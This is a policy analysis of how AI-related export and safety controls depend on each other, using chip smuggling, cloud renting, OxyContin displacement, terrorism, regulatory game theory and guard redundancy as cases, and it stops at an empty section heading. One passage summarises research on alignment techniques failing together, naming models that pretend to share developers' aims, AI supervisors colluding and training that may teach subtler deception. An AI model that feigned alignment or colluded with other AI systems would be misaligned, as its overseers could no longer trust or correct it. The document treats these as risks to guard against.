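Even where the routes add up, the controls may depend on each other if the harm requires a minimum amount of computing power. Suppose a dangerous model takes 60 units to train. Both controls together limit the company to 50, while either one alone leaves it with at least 120. If better algorithms later cut the requirement to 40, the two together no longer prevent the harm. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". A correct map of these dependencies can therefore become wrong when the requirement falls, even if no rule changes.

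Prices are one clue to which route matters most. If restricted buyers pay far more than the normal price for smuggled chips but rent computing power at the same price as everyone else, then renting is probably the open route, and further work against smuggling will achieve little until someone deals with renting.

### Controls that check the same route

Other controls act one after another on the same route. Suppose exporters check every buyer's papers and miss 20 out of 100 dangerous buyers. Government inspectors also visit the buyers and miss 30 out of 100 dangerous ones. If the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, 6 out of 100 dangerous buyers get past both (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). Without the inspections, 20 would get through.

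However, the same forgeries may fool both the exporters and the inspectors. If the inspectors miss everyone whom the exporters miss, 20 dangerous buyers get through with or without inspections, so dropping the inspections does no harm. Dropping the paper check would still do harm, since the inspectors alone miss 30.

Let q be the share of the exporters' misses that the inspectors miss too. The share of dangerous buyers who get past both checks is 0.2 × q, and the marginal contribution of the inspections is

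0.2 − 0.2q = 0.2 × (1 − q)

If the checks are independent, q is 0.3 and the inspections stop 14 of the 20 buyers in every 100 who would otherwise have got through. If q is 1 they stop none, and if q is 0 they stop all 20. The inspectors' overall success rate is 70% in all three cases, so a reviewer can't use it to decide whether to drop the inspections.

Two independent checks on the same route are substitutes, so each stops fewer additional dangerous buyers when the other is present. The inspections would stop 70 dangerous buyers if they were the only check, but they add only 14 to what the exporters already stop. Removing one of these checks leaves the other in place, but removing the only control on one route can make the control on another route useless.

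To estimate q, a regulator could run known smuggling cases through both checks and count how many of the first check's misses the second one catches. This will tend to make q look too low, because the known cases leave out smugglers who got past every check. Test purchases would avoid this problem if the testers were as resourceful as real smugglers.

### Controls that fail together

The same question arises for the techniques developers use to make models safe. A law may tell a developer to reduce a risk without saying how, and the developer may respond with several safeguards that share a weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much a shared weakness can matter. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is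 still 0.1, so using all ten gives no more protection than using one.

The two researchers then compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most familiar technique, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. A second technique replaces the human raters with an AI system that follows written principles. A third, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.

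These three techniques are cheap enough that developers are likely to use them, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail if capabilities advance too far or too suddenly, or if a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims. All three also depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce, and on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. If someone trains a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, none of the three reliably stops it from behaving badly in general. In the two that use AI supervisors, the systems involved might also collude.

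Other pairs share fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is pretending. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai's table, the only clear weakness they share is that safe behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Combining debate with representation engineering might therefore help more than combining two kinds of feedback, though nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

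Dung and Mai base these judgements on argument rather than experiments, and call them exploratory. Their table and text disagree about iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. In the table they list it as having no special weakness to deception or collusion, but in the text they warn of both. A shared weakness shows only that two techniques could fail under the same conditions. Finding q would require measuring how often they do.

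Koopmanschap and Barten compare several ways of finding hidden data centres. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Its electricity use also resembles that of millions of ordinary businesses, and it employs fewer people who might report it. Satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers may therefore work well together against large sites, but all three become less useful as sites get smaller. An estimate of q based on large sites would be too optimistic for small ones.

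Evaders can also deliberately make checks fail together. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme in which servers went to China and inspectors were shown non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only compares stickers with a list in effect repeats the paper check. The paper recommends testing whether the equipment runs. It also discusses a method that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer signals from servers at known places. A false sticker would not affect this method, but the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

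### When removing a control can raise protection

In both numerical examples, removing a control sometimes made no difference but never improved protection. Reliability theory, the branch of engineering that studies how the failure of parts affects a whole system, has a general result of this kind. Let xᵢ be 1 if part i works and 0 if it doesn't, and let φ(x₁, …, xₙ) be 1 if the whole system works and 0 if it fails. Engineers call a system coherent if every part matters in some situation and φ never falls when a part goes from failed to working. *Rational expectations as a tool for predicting failure* (2021) explains the second condition by saying that a part's failure may make the system worse but can't make it better.

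For controls, φ is 1 when the regime prevents the harm and 0 when it doesn't. If the regime is coherent, removing a working control never raises φ, whichever of the other controls succeed or fail. The probability that the regime prevents the harm is the average of φ over all combinations of successes and failures among the other controls, weighted by how likely each combination is, so removing the control can't raise that probability either. *Combinatorial Koszul Homology* (2008) states the same condition for parts with several levels of performance, so the argument also covers a control that a government weakens without removing.

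The argument works only if removing the control leaves the probabilities of the other combinations unchanged. Evaders, developers and officials must behave as they did before, and the other controls must keep the same resources. The argument still holds if a company switches routes, as in the earlier example, because a company that always takes the route with the most computing power can't end up with less when another route opens.

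A gain in protection must therefore come from one of three sources. People may change their behaviour; developers who had relied on the control, for example, may take more care once it is gone. Removing the control may free staff or money that can do more good elsewhere. Or the control may itself have been causing harm, which makes the system non-coherent. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) describes non-coherent systems, in which a working part can contribute to the failure of the whole. Dung and Mai give a possible example from AI, where training that uses representation engineering to suppress deception might teach a model to deceive more skilfully.

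Anyone who argues that dropping a control would make people safer should be able to say which of the three applies. Showing that the control is leaky or useless isn't enough, because removing a useless control may save a lot of money but leaves protection unchanged. In the first section's invented example, a customer check did slight harm on its own through a change in behaviour, because some renters moved to providers that kept no records.

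### Links through law, information and staff

Some controls depend on each other in ways that a list of routes won't reveal, because the wording of one rule may rely on another. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 licence requirement for data centres applies to chips with the classification numbers 3A090 and 4A090 and to certain related items. The same numbers determine which chips need a licence for sale to China. If the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the performance limit in 3A090 so that exporters could sell a popular chip freely, data centres could also rent that chip to Chinese companies without a licence, even if officials had considered only sales.

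A similar problem can arise when a government deletes a rule that contains something other controls rely on. When the Bureau formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide scope of a provision that applies American export law to certain chips made abroad. Without that scope, many chips in third countries might have been outside American export law, and so outside the new duty for data centres.

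Finding legal links mostly takes careful reading. A reviewer can list every definition, classification number, exception and country group in the rule she wants to drop, then search the other rules and official guidance for each one. Reading only the section that created the control isn't enough, since the Bureau of Industry and Security amended ten separate parts of the export regulations in its November rule. She should also check what gives each control its legal authority. The 2023 US executive order contained both reporting duties for large training runs and identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and both lost the order's backing when the president revoked it in January 2025.

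A control may also supply information that another control uses. Inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a data centre only if they know which chips should be there. Avellar and Grunewald note that the Bureau could get this information from licence applications and export filings. These records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it still has, and the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an inventory. Data centres in a special programme for approved users must keep inventories and report twice a year. If a government stopped requiring licences for an allied country, inspectors there would lose the applications, though a reporting duty might replace most of the information. The November rule already has a similar arrangement for American-owned companies in five countries. These companies don't need the new licence if the exporter reports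 the shipment.

Even a control that fails to stop a sale may produce useful records. *5G CATS* (2026) describes several prosecutions for smuggling Nvidia chips, including one of a California server dealer arrested in October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false papers about the final user. Months or years later, investigators in these cases pieced together what had happened from shipping and payment records. The licence requirement gave the smugglers a reason to falsify papers, which can serve as evidence against them. A reviewer who counted only the shipments that the requirement stopped would miss this contribution.

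Cloud controls could give a regulator information for enforcing a training-compute threshold. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record, for billing, which chips each customer uses and for how long. A regulator could compare these records with what developers report, but the comparison would be incomplete because each provider sees only its own customers and none sees chips that a developer owns. Software can also identify AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. It has done so with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

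To find these links, a reviewer can ask the people who run each control what information they use and where it comes from. She can also trace a sample of chips from the factory to the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald list the documents that a chip should leave behind, including the licence, the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. If the trail depends on a document that only one control requires, dropping that control would break the trail. Records of past investigations can also help, especially if they include the source of the first clue.

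Several controls may also depend on the same staff. The Bureau handles licences, inspections and investigations. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. The November rule adds work because existing data centres with large Chinese customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep serving them. If the officials who assess those applications also handle chip sales, delays or hurried decisions may spread from one control to the other.

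Enforcement may compete with advice to companies in the same way. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise reports rising penalties and a slowdown in government training. Exporters have to check their customers themselves, and some will do it badly if nobody explains what to look for.

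When two controls share staff, dropping one can make the rules more or less protective. In an invented example, an office has ten inspectors. Five check licence papers and stop 5 dangerous shipments a year, while the other five visit data centres and stop 20. If the office drops the licences and sends all ten on visits, they might stop 35, which is 10 more than before. This is a gain only if ending licensing lets fewer than 10 more dangerous shipments through. If the inspectors relied on the licence papers to decide where to go, ten may find less without the papers than five did with them. And if the legislature cuts five posts along with the licences, the office has no extra inspectors to send on visits.

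Organisation charts may not show which controls depend on the same people, because one team can serve several programmes and two teams can wait for the same lawyer or translator. Time records are better evidence. A reviewer can also check what other work slowed down the last time one control suddenly took up more staff time. If she finds staff working on a low-value control, she should ask whether the office could move them without abolishing the control. This may be easy for optional inspections, but it's harder for licences, because companies need an answer to their applications.

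### How the map goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to leave out a route. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Bureau advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power over the internet. So although the licences of October 2022 restricted chip sales, renting the same chips abroad remained legal until November 2026. Someone who mapped only what legally counted as an export would have left out renting. In the example with two routes, she would have concluded that the licence removed 80 of the 100 units. With renting included and no cloud rule, the correct figure is zero.

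Leaving out a route can also make a pair of controls look more effective than it is. Suppose the company in that example can obtain 90 units by combining weaker chips. With both controls in force, it gets 90 units instead of 30, so the two together remove 10 units, not 70. A reviewer who missed this route would correctly say that the controls rely on each other but would greatly overestimate how much protection is lost by dropping one.

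A reviewer is less likely to miss a route if she starts from what the evader needs and asks people with practical experience how they would get it. She should also treat published lists with care, because they usually have to limit their scope. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave out consumer graphics chips, but the servers in the California case allegedly contained Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming chips as well as its A100 and H100 data-centre chips.

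Another check is to compare the number of chips on the map with the number manufacturers have produced. If the map shows far fewer, some chips are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable, but that the owners of around a million chips may still be unknown. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use. That million is a rough limit on how much computing power could be hidden, and doesn't show that anyone is hiding it.

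The other common mistake is to test controls one at a time. A reviewer who starts with no controls and tries the licence and the cloud rule separately will find that each does nothing alone, and may reject both. Starting with all the controls in force and removing one avoids this, but it can mislead when two checks catch mostly the same people, like the two inspections in the first section. If different departments review the two checks, each may correctly report that its own check adds little and then drop it, leaving neither in place.

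Governments should test controls together if they might drop them together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten controls form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible regimes, counting the one with no controls, and few governments could examine them all. They can use the map to choose which groups to test first: controls that cover the same route, controls that guard alternative routes to the same harm, and controls that share a legal definition, a set of records or a team of inspectors. When a government drops one control in a group, the results for the others are out of date, so they have to be tested again before another is dropped.

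## Predicting how evaders and developers will respond

A dependency map shows where evaders could go when a control closes their route, but not how many will go or how much harm they will do there. Developers who obey the law also react, for example by doing less safety work once a rule requires another firm to do it. Both kinds of reaction affect a control's marginal contribution, and either can make it negative.

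### The arithmetic of displacement

According to the American Economic Association, drug policy experts call displacement the "balloon" effect because a problem squeezed in one place reappears in another. Whether suppressing the problem in one place is worthwhile depends on how much of it reappears elsewhere and how harmful it is there.

Suppose 100 units of a risky activity use one route, and each unit causes expected harm h₁. A control closes the route. A share t of the activity moves to a second route, where each unit causes harm h₂, and the rest stops. Harm was 100 × h₁ before the closure and is 100 × t × h₂ after it, so closing the route makes matters worse when

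t × h₂ > h₁

With the invented values h₁ = 0.3, h₂ = 1 and t = 0.5, harm rises from 30 to 50 even though half of the activity has stopped. The break-even value of t is h₁ / h₂, or 30% here. If there are several alternative routes, the analyst adds up t × h across them.

It often makes sense to compare the harms before estimating t. Since t can't be more than 1, closing a route can't increase harm unless some alternative is worse per unit. Sometimes the alternative is less harmful, as when a company rents chips instead of buying them and so leaves records with a provider who can cut it off. If the company instead turns to hidden chips that no government can inspect, each unit of computing power probably becomes more dangerous.

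A control on the second route can change the answer. Suppose it would lower h₂ from 1 to 0.4, and nobody uses the second route while the first is open.

| Controls in force | Where the activity goes | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 units on the first route | 30 |
| Closure of the first route | 50 units on the second route | 50 |
| Control on the second route | 100 units on the first route | 30 |
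| Both | 50 units on the second route | 20 |

With the first route closed, dropping the control on the second route raises harm from 20 to 50, which is worse than having no controls. That control looks easy to drop because it does not reduce harm on its own.

### OxyContin and heroin

Good measurements of displacement are rare, because they require both a route that closed suddenly and reliable figures for what people did next. One of the best-studied cases is OxyContin, a painkiller made by Purdue Pharma that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped supplying the original pill to pharmacies and sold only a version that is hard to crush or dissolve.

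The change happened in every US state at once, so nobody could compare states with and without the new pill. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how much OxyContin misuse they had beforehand. In a national survey covering 2004 to 2009, the share of people who reported misusing it ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states like Rhode Island.

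Deaths followed that pattern. Before 2010, heroin deaths had moved in the same way in states with high and low misuse. From 2011 they diverged. For each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, misuse fell by 0.8 points after the change, and by 2013 there were about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 3.1 additional deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse that the new pill removed. (The national rate in 2010 was only 1.0.)

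Alpert and colleagues tested other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths. The rise tracked states' earlier misuse of OxyContin, not their misuse of painkillers in general. It persisted when they left out Florida, which was closing down its "pill mills" at about the same time. Heroin prices hadn't fallen more in the states with high OxyContin misuse, and cocaine deaths didn't rise similarly.

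They found no clear change in total overdose deaths, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Extra deaths from heroin, and perhaps from synthetic opioids, seem to have offset any fall in deaths from prescription opioids. In the formula's terms, t × h₂ roughly equaled h₁.

The study's best-known estimate, that the new pill explains as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013, is less certain. It comes from a calculation in which deaths rose by 101% and would have risen by 21% without the new pill. Elsewhere the paper describes the rise over the same years as three-fold. If the rate tripled from 1.0 to 3.0 deaths per 100,000, the 1.10 that the calculation attributes to the new pill would be about 55% of the increase.

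A small survey cited in the paper gives a rough idea of t. Of 153 OxyContin users, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had switched to heroin, which is about 23% of the sample. Only 3% had given up drugs. Most of the others presumably kept using OxyContin, so t should be calculated only among those who left it, nearly two thirds of whom went to heroin. At that rate, the change would increase deaths in this group if heroin were more than about 1.6 times as deadly per user as OxyContin. But the survey covered people in treatment programmes, who may have been more inclined than other users to find a substitute.

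### A missing substitute and a longer view

Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, argue that Alpert and colleagues left out the most obvious alternative, generic oxycodone. Other manufacturers' pills contained the same drug, and people could still crush them. Using federal records of every pain pill sold between 2006 and 2014, Zhang and Guth found that OxyContin was a much smaller part of the market than researchers had assumed. Alpert and colleagues cited estimates from 2000 and 2002 that put it at about 70% of oxycodone, but by 2006 its share was 18% by weight.

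These records let Zhang and Guth study metropolitan areas instead of whole states and separate the two kinds of pill. They estimate that in areas with high OxyContin misuse, generic oxycodone offset 68% of the fall in OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose with an area's earlier exposure to generics, not with its exposure to OxyContin. In an area with one standard deviation more exposure to generics, heroin deaths had risen by 2012 by 40.8% of their 2009 level. When Zhang and Guth left generics out of the analysis, OxyContin again appeared to be responsible, as in the earlier result.

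It is hard to say who is right. Alpert and colleagues accounted for painkiller misuse in general, which is not the same as misuse of generic oxycodone. Zhang and Guth's measure is also indirect, since it combines local sales with state-level survey answers about OxyContin and Percocet, another oxycodone brand. Both teams agree that many users moved to a substitute and that total deaths didn't clearly fall, but they disagree about which substitute, and so about h₂. If people mostly moved to generics, h₂ was close to h₁, and the new pill should have removed about a third of the harm from the OxyContin it displaced. OxyContin was such a small part of the market that a gain this size might not show up in the death figures.

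Closing a route can also do little good because the route never accounted for much of the harm. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, a study of the Canadian debate over making such pills compulsory, reports that most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve people injecting or snorting pills meant for swallowing.

Abby Alpert, the first author of the 2018 paper, warned that its results covered only the short run, since a pill that is harder to misuse might lead fewer people to start. But Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017 and found that total overdose deaths rose more in states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010. Deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, also rose more in those states. Powell and Pacula think the new customers helped illegal drug markets grow and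 develop new products.

Their study defines exposure much as the 2018 paper does, so the objection about generics probably applies to it too. If they are right, though, h₂ isn't fixed, because the arrival of displaced users made the second route more dangerous for everyone on it, including people who had never taken OxyContin. An analyst who measured h₂ in 2009, when few people used heroin, would have underestimated the eventual harm.

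AI controls could have a similar effect. A handful of companies trying to buy smuggled chips will support a few middlemen, while several hundred might support a professional trade with its own warehouses and forgers. That trade would also serve buyers who had previously found smuggling too difficult.

### Metal detectors and other attacks

Terrorists also switch methods when one becomes harder. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports in other countries followed.

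Enders and Sandler sorted the incidents by type and used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of incidents of each type from the recent numbers of every type. For each of the six policies they examined, they added a term that switches on when the policy begins. The method can therefore detect a policy's effect on attacks it wasn't aimed at.

After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and threats decreased, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased in places without detectors. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings decreased while assassinations increased. An American air raid on Libya in 1986, meant to deter terrorism in general, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

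These results are evidence that displacement happened, but they don't show whether the metal detectors did more harm than good. The analysis counts incidents, and a hijacked airliner may hold hundreds of people while a kidnapping involves only one. For embassies the difference may go the other way, since an attack on a building can leave everyone unhurt, while an assassination by definition kills someone. The effects of the detectors are also hard to separate in quarterly data from those of an agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers, which was reached in February 1973, a month after screening began.

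Metal detectors made one type of attack harder but left terrorists with the same money and recruits to use on others. A policy that reduced their money or recruits would have limited every type of attack. Similarly, a chip control that restricts one sales channel encourages buyers to use another. A limit on the machines that make advanced chips reduces the supply to all channels, at least until someone else learns to build the machines.

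### Reopening a route

If closing a route did harm, reopening it may seem certain to help, but this is true only if the displaced activity comes back. In the first numerical example, closing the route left 50 units on the second route and stopped the other 50. Suppose the government now removes the control. The 50 units that had stopped resume on the first route and add 15 to the harm (50 × 0.3). If a share r of the displaced units also returns, each returning unit causes 0.7 less harm than before. Total harm is then

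50 + 15 − 35r = 65 − 35r

Once the control is removed, harm falls to 30, the original level, if everyone returns, and rises to 65 if nobody does. Removal reduces harm only if r, the share who return, is above about 43%.

Evidence that a control backfired when it was introduced is weak evidence about what will happen when it is removed, because people who switched to a substitute often have reasons not to switch back. Someone who is dependent on heroin may not go back to pills when pills become easier to crush. A company that has spent two years rewriting its software for Chinese chips may keep using them after American licences become easy to get, since switching back would cost money and the licences might disappear again.

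To estimate t or r for an AI control, a reviewer could adapt the method used for OxyContin. She would rank companies or countries by how much they relied on a route before the rules changed, then check whether the most reliant changed their behaviour more than the least reliant. She would need to include every close substitute, such as gaming chips and older models, because leaving one out may lead her to attribute the change to the wrong product. She would also need to base the ranking on data from before the announcement, since buyers who expect a route to close tend to stock up.

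Before a rule changes, she can't measure switching and can only ask who would be able to switch. A large developer with its own engineers has more options than a small laboratory with one supplier. Averages may mislead her, because the most capable evaders are likely to switch most easily and may also be the most dangerous. If a closure stops 90 amateurs and sends 10 professionals to a route that nobody monitors, t, the share who switch, is only 0.1, but those 10 may have accounted for most of the harm.

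### When one developer leaves safety to another

Developers who obey the law can still leave safety work to another firm. For many AI products, a general-purpose developer trains a large model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study what happens when a safety rule applies to one of the two companies.

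In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The developer brings the product to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so it earns revenue r × β₁. The developer receives a share δ of this and the specialist receives the rest. Each firm's cost increases with the square of the safety it adds. Their profits, which the paper calls utilities, are

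Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each firm.

The regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both. The developer then chooses β₀, knowing how the specialist will respond, and the specialist chooses β₁ last. Either firm can withdraw if it would lose money, and then there is no product and both earn nothing.

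The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to an example in which c₀ = c₁ = r = 1 and the firms share revenue equally, so δ = 0.5.

Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals the extra revenue, so it adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

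Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.40, a level the product already exceeds. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist must supply the full 0.40 itself. It then earns only 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.40² = 0.04, but that is better than withdrawing. The developer earns 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 and spends nothing. This is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it stops investing and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

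Without the floor, this plan would have failed. If the developer had invested nothing, the specialist would have added just its usual 0.25, leaving the developer with only 0.125. The rule guarantees that the specialist will make up the shortfall.

The effect on safety depends on the size of the floor. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue by cutting its investment than it would save. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A floor above 0.50 raises it, because the specialist must then deliver more than the two firms would have achieved by themselves. With a floor of 0.60, for example, the developer invests about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and safety is 0.60.

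Laufer and colleagues prove that in any game of this form where both firms get some of the revenue, some floor on the specialist alone, set below the unregulated level of safety, makes the product less safe. If the floor is just below the unregulated level, a developer that cuts its investment loses only a tiny amount of revenue, because the product still ends up at the floor. But the developer saves a substantial part of its costs, and this saving doesn't shrink as the floor approaches the unregulated level.

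Backfiring also occurs when the firms can renegotiate their shares after hearing about the rule. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with different floors and shares, and found cases of backfiring under all three bargaining methods they tried. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer has a larger share of the revenue. With δ = 0.2 in the numerical example, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 lower safety.

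### A floor that seems idle

Suppose the regulator also requires the developer to invest at least 0.25, the amount the developer would invest without any regulation. The developer then invests 0.25 instead of nothing, the specialist adds 0.25, and safety returns to 0.50.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
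| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Removing only the floor on the developer lowers safety to 0.40, though a reviewer might easily conclude that this floor is redundant. When both floors are in place, the developer does no more than it would have done in an unregulated market, and would truthfully say so if asked. Removing only the floor on the specialist does no harm, and neither does removing both at once. If the government wants to abolish the two floors one after the other, it should start with the specialist's.

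The developer's floor can be lower than 0.25 and still work. With a floor of 0.12, investing the minimum would cost the developer 0.0144 and leave a profit of 0.1856. It earns slightly more, 0.1875, by investing 0.25, so it does that instead. The lowest floor that works is about 0.112, less than half of what the developer then invests. With a floor of 0.10, the developer would invest only the minimum and safety would stay at 0.40. A requirement may therefore protect people even when firms exceed it by a wide margin, because it rules out a much worse choice that another rule has made profitable.

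In the previous example, a reviewer was right to keep the developer's floor, but when the rule on the specialist is stronger, the specialist's floor is the one to keep. Laufer and colleagues give an example with floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist. Safety rises to 1, and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both firms would have liked to invest this much without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do so until the rules required it. By the same formulas, removing the developer's floor leaves safety at 1, though the specialist's profit falls to zero. Removing the specialist's floor lowers safety to 0.75.

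### How far to trust the model

The full model includes performance as well as safety. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring still occurs in this model whenever firms would invest in both qualities without regulation. If the market paid nothing for safety, an unregulated product would have none, so no safety floor could make it less safe. The danger is therefore greatest where firms already do a fair amount of safety work voluntarily. Several leading AI developers do so today, though perhaps for reasons other than revenue, such as reputation or their founders' beliefs. A developer with such motives has less reason to cut back when a specialist's duties increase.

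The proofs cover one developer and one specialist, with costs that rise as the square of effort. Laufer and colleagues leave competition for later research, though it could matter a great deal. A developer that sells to hundreds of specialists, only some of them regulated, would lose revenue from the unregulated ones by neglecting safety. Specialists who can choose between developers might refuse a model that leaves all the safety work to them. But if every developer expects the same rule, they may all cut back on safety.

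The model also treats safety from the two firms as interchangeable, so a specialist can fully make up for a developer's neglect. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer himself notes that a company using an AI model can't easily identify weaknesses inherited from the developer. If so, 0.40 of safety added at the end may be worth less than 0.40 shared between the two firms, and the real loss would be greater than calculated. Adaptation can also weaken the developer's safeguards, but the model assumes that the specialist never lowers safety.

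Laufer writes that the model is "not a measure of any existing law". The model assumes that regulators can observe safety and enforce a floor perfectly. Nobody has shown that a real developer cut its safety work because of a rule on its customers. The numbers 0.40 and 0.112 have no counterpart in any statute. A reviewer can't tell directly whether a real floor is weak, because that depends on how safe products would be without it.

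However, she can look for signs of the mechanism. If a duty on hospitals or banks that use AI took effect on a known date, she could check whether developers changed their testing budgets, documentation or contract warranties around then. A developer that starts telling customers to do their own safety testing may be shifting the work to them. If she finds no such changes, she has less reason to keep a developer's duty that appears to have no effect.

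### When more guards make a site less secure

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case that removing a layer of protection can sometimes help. After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that more guards might reduce security. Layers can fail together, as when the same forgery fools two inspectors, but Sagan was also concerned with how people behave when they know someone else is on duty.

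Guards who share responsibility may each make less effort, which Sagan calls social shirking. Suppose one guard working alone notices 90% of intruders. If a second guard is equally alert and misses intruders for unrelated reasons, the two together notice 99%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and notices only 65%, together they notice about 88% (1 − 0.35²), which is worse than one guard alone. Adding the second guard does harm only if shirking is severe enough to push each guard's rate below about 68%. Milder shirking reduces the benefit without eliminating it.

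Overconfidence is a problem even if the guards remain alert, because people who believe a system is well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid. If a second test before release halves the chance that an AI model fails dangerously, a developer may feel able to release a more capable model. If that model's failure would do three times as much damage, expected harm rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The test still works as intended, so a reviewer who measured only how many faults it caught would rate it highly.

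Sagan also points out that every additional guard might be a thief. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of ten is disloyal is about 10%. The same concern applies to rules that give more outside testers access to a model's weights, since someone could steal the weights from any of them.

These arguments show how an extra layer could do harm, but they don't establish how often it does. Guards are most likely to shirk when nobody can tell which of them missed an intruder, and when each knows about the other and thinks the other is reliable. An exporter who faces prosecution for a bad sale has a strong reason to stay careful even if government inspectors visit the buyer later, but that reason is weaker if the exporter can plead that the inspectors approved the buyer.

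In Laufer's model, removing a rule can help for a similar reason. When the only rule is the specialist's floor of 0.40, abolishing it raises safety to 0.50, because the developer can no longer rely on the specialist to fill the gap and starts investing again. Real organisations may not recover so quickly. An exporter that dismissed its compliance staff when inspections began would need time to hire and train new ones if they ended, and some dangerous buyers would get through in the meantime.

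Regulators can often reduce shirking without removing a layer. They could send known test cases through each check separately and publish the results, so that each team would be judged on its own performance. Before removing a layer on Sagan's grounds, a reviewer should look for evidence that it has made the others careless. She could compare how many suspicious orders exporters reported before and after inspections started, or in countries that inspectors visit and countries that they don't. If exporters report just as many where inspectors visit, they are probably not leaving the work to the inspectors.

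## What happened when other industries were partly deregulated

Models and studies of displacement suggest how dropping a control could do harm, but they rarely show a government dropping one. Economic deregulation provides better evidence, because governments have often freed one part of an industry while still controlling another. Partial deregulation was an expensive failure in California's electricity market and among American savings and loan associations. Raising American speed limits may have saved lives at first, though researchers dispute this, and most economists consider the partial deregulation of airlines a success. Many of these controls were not meant to prevent injury, so the harm is often money that utilities or taxpayers lost.

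### Electricity in California

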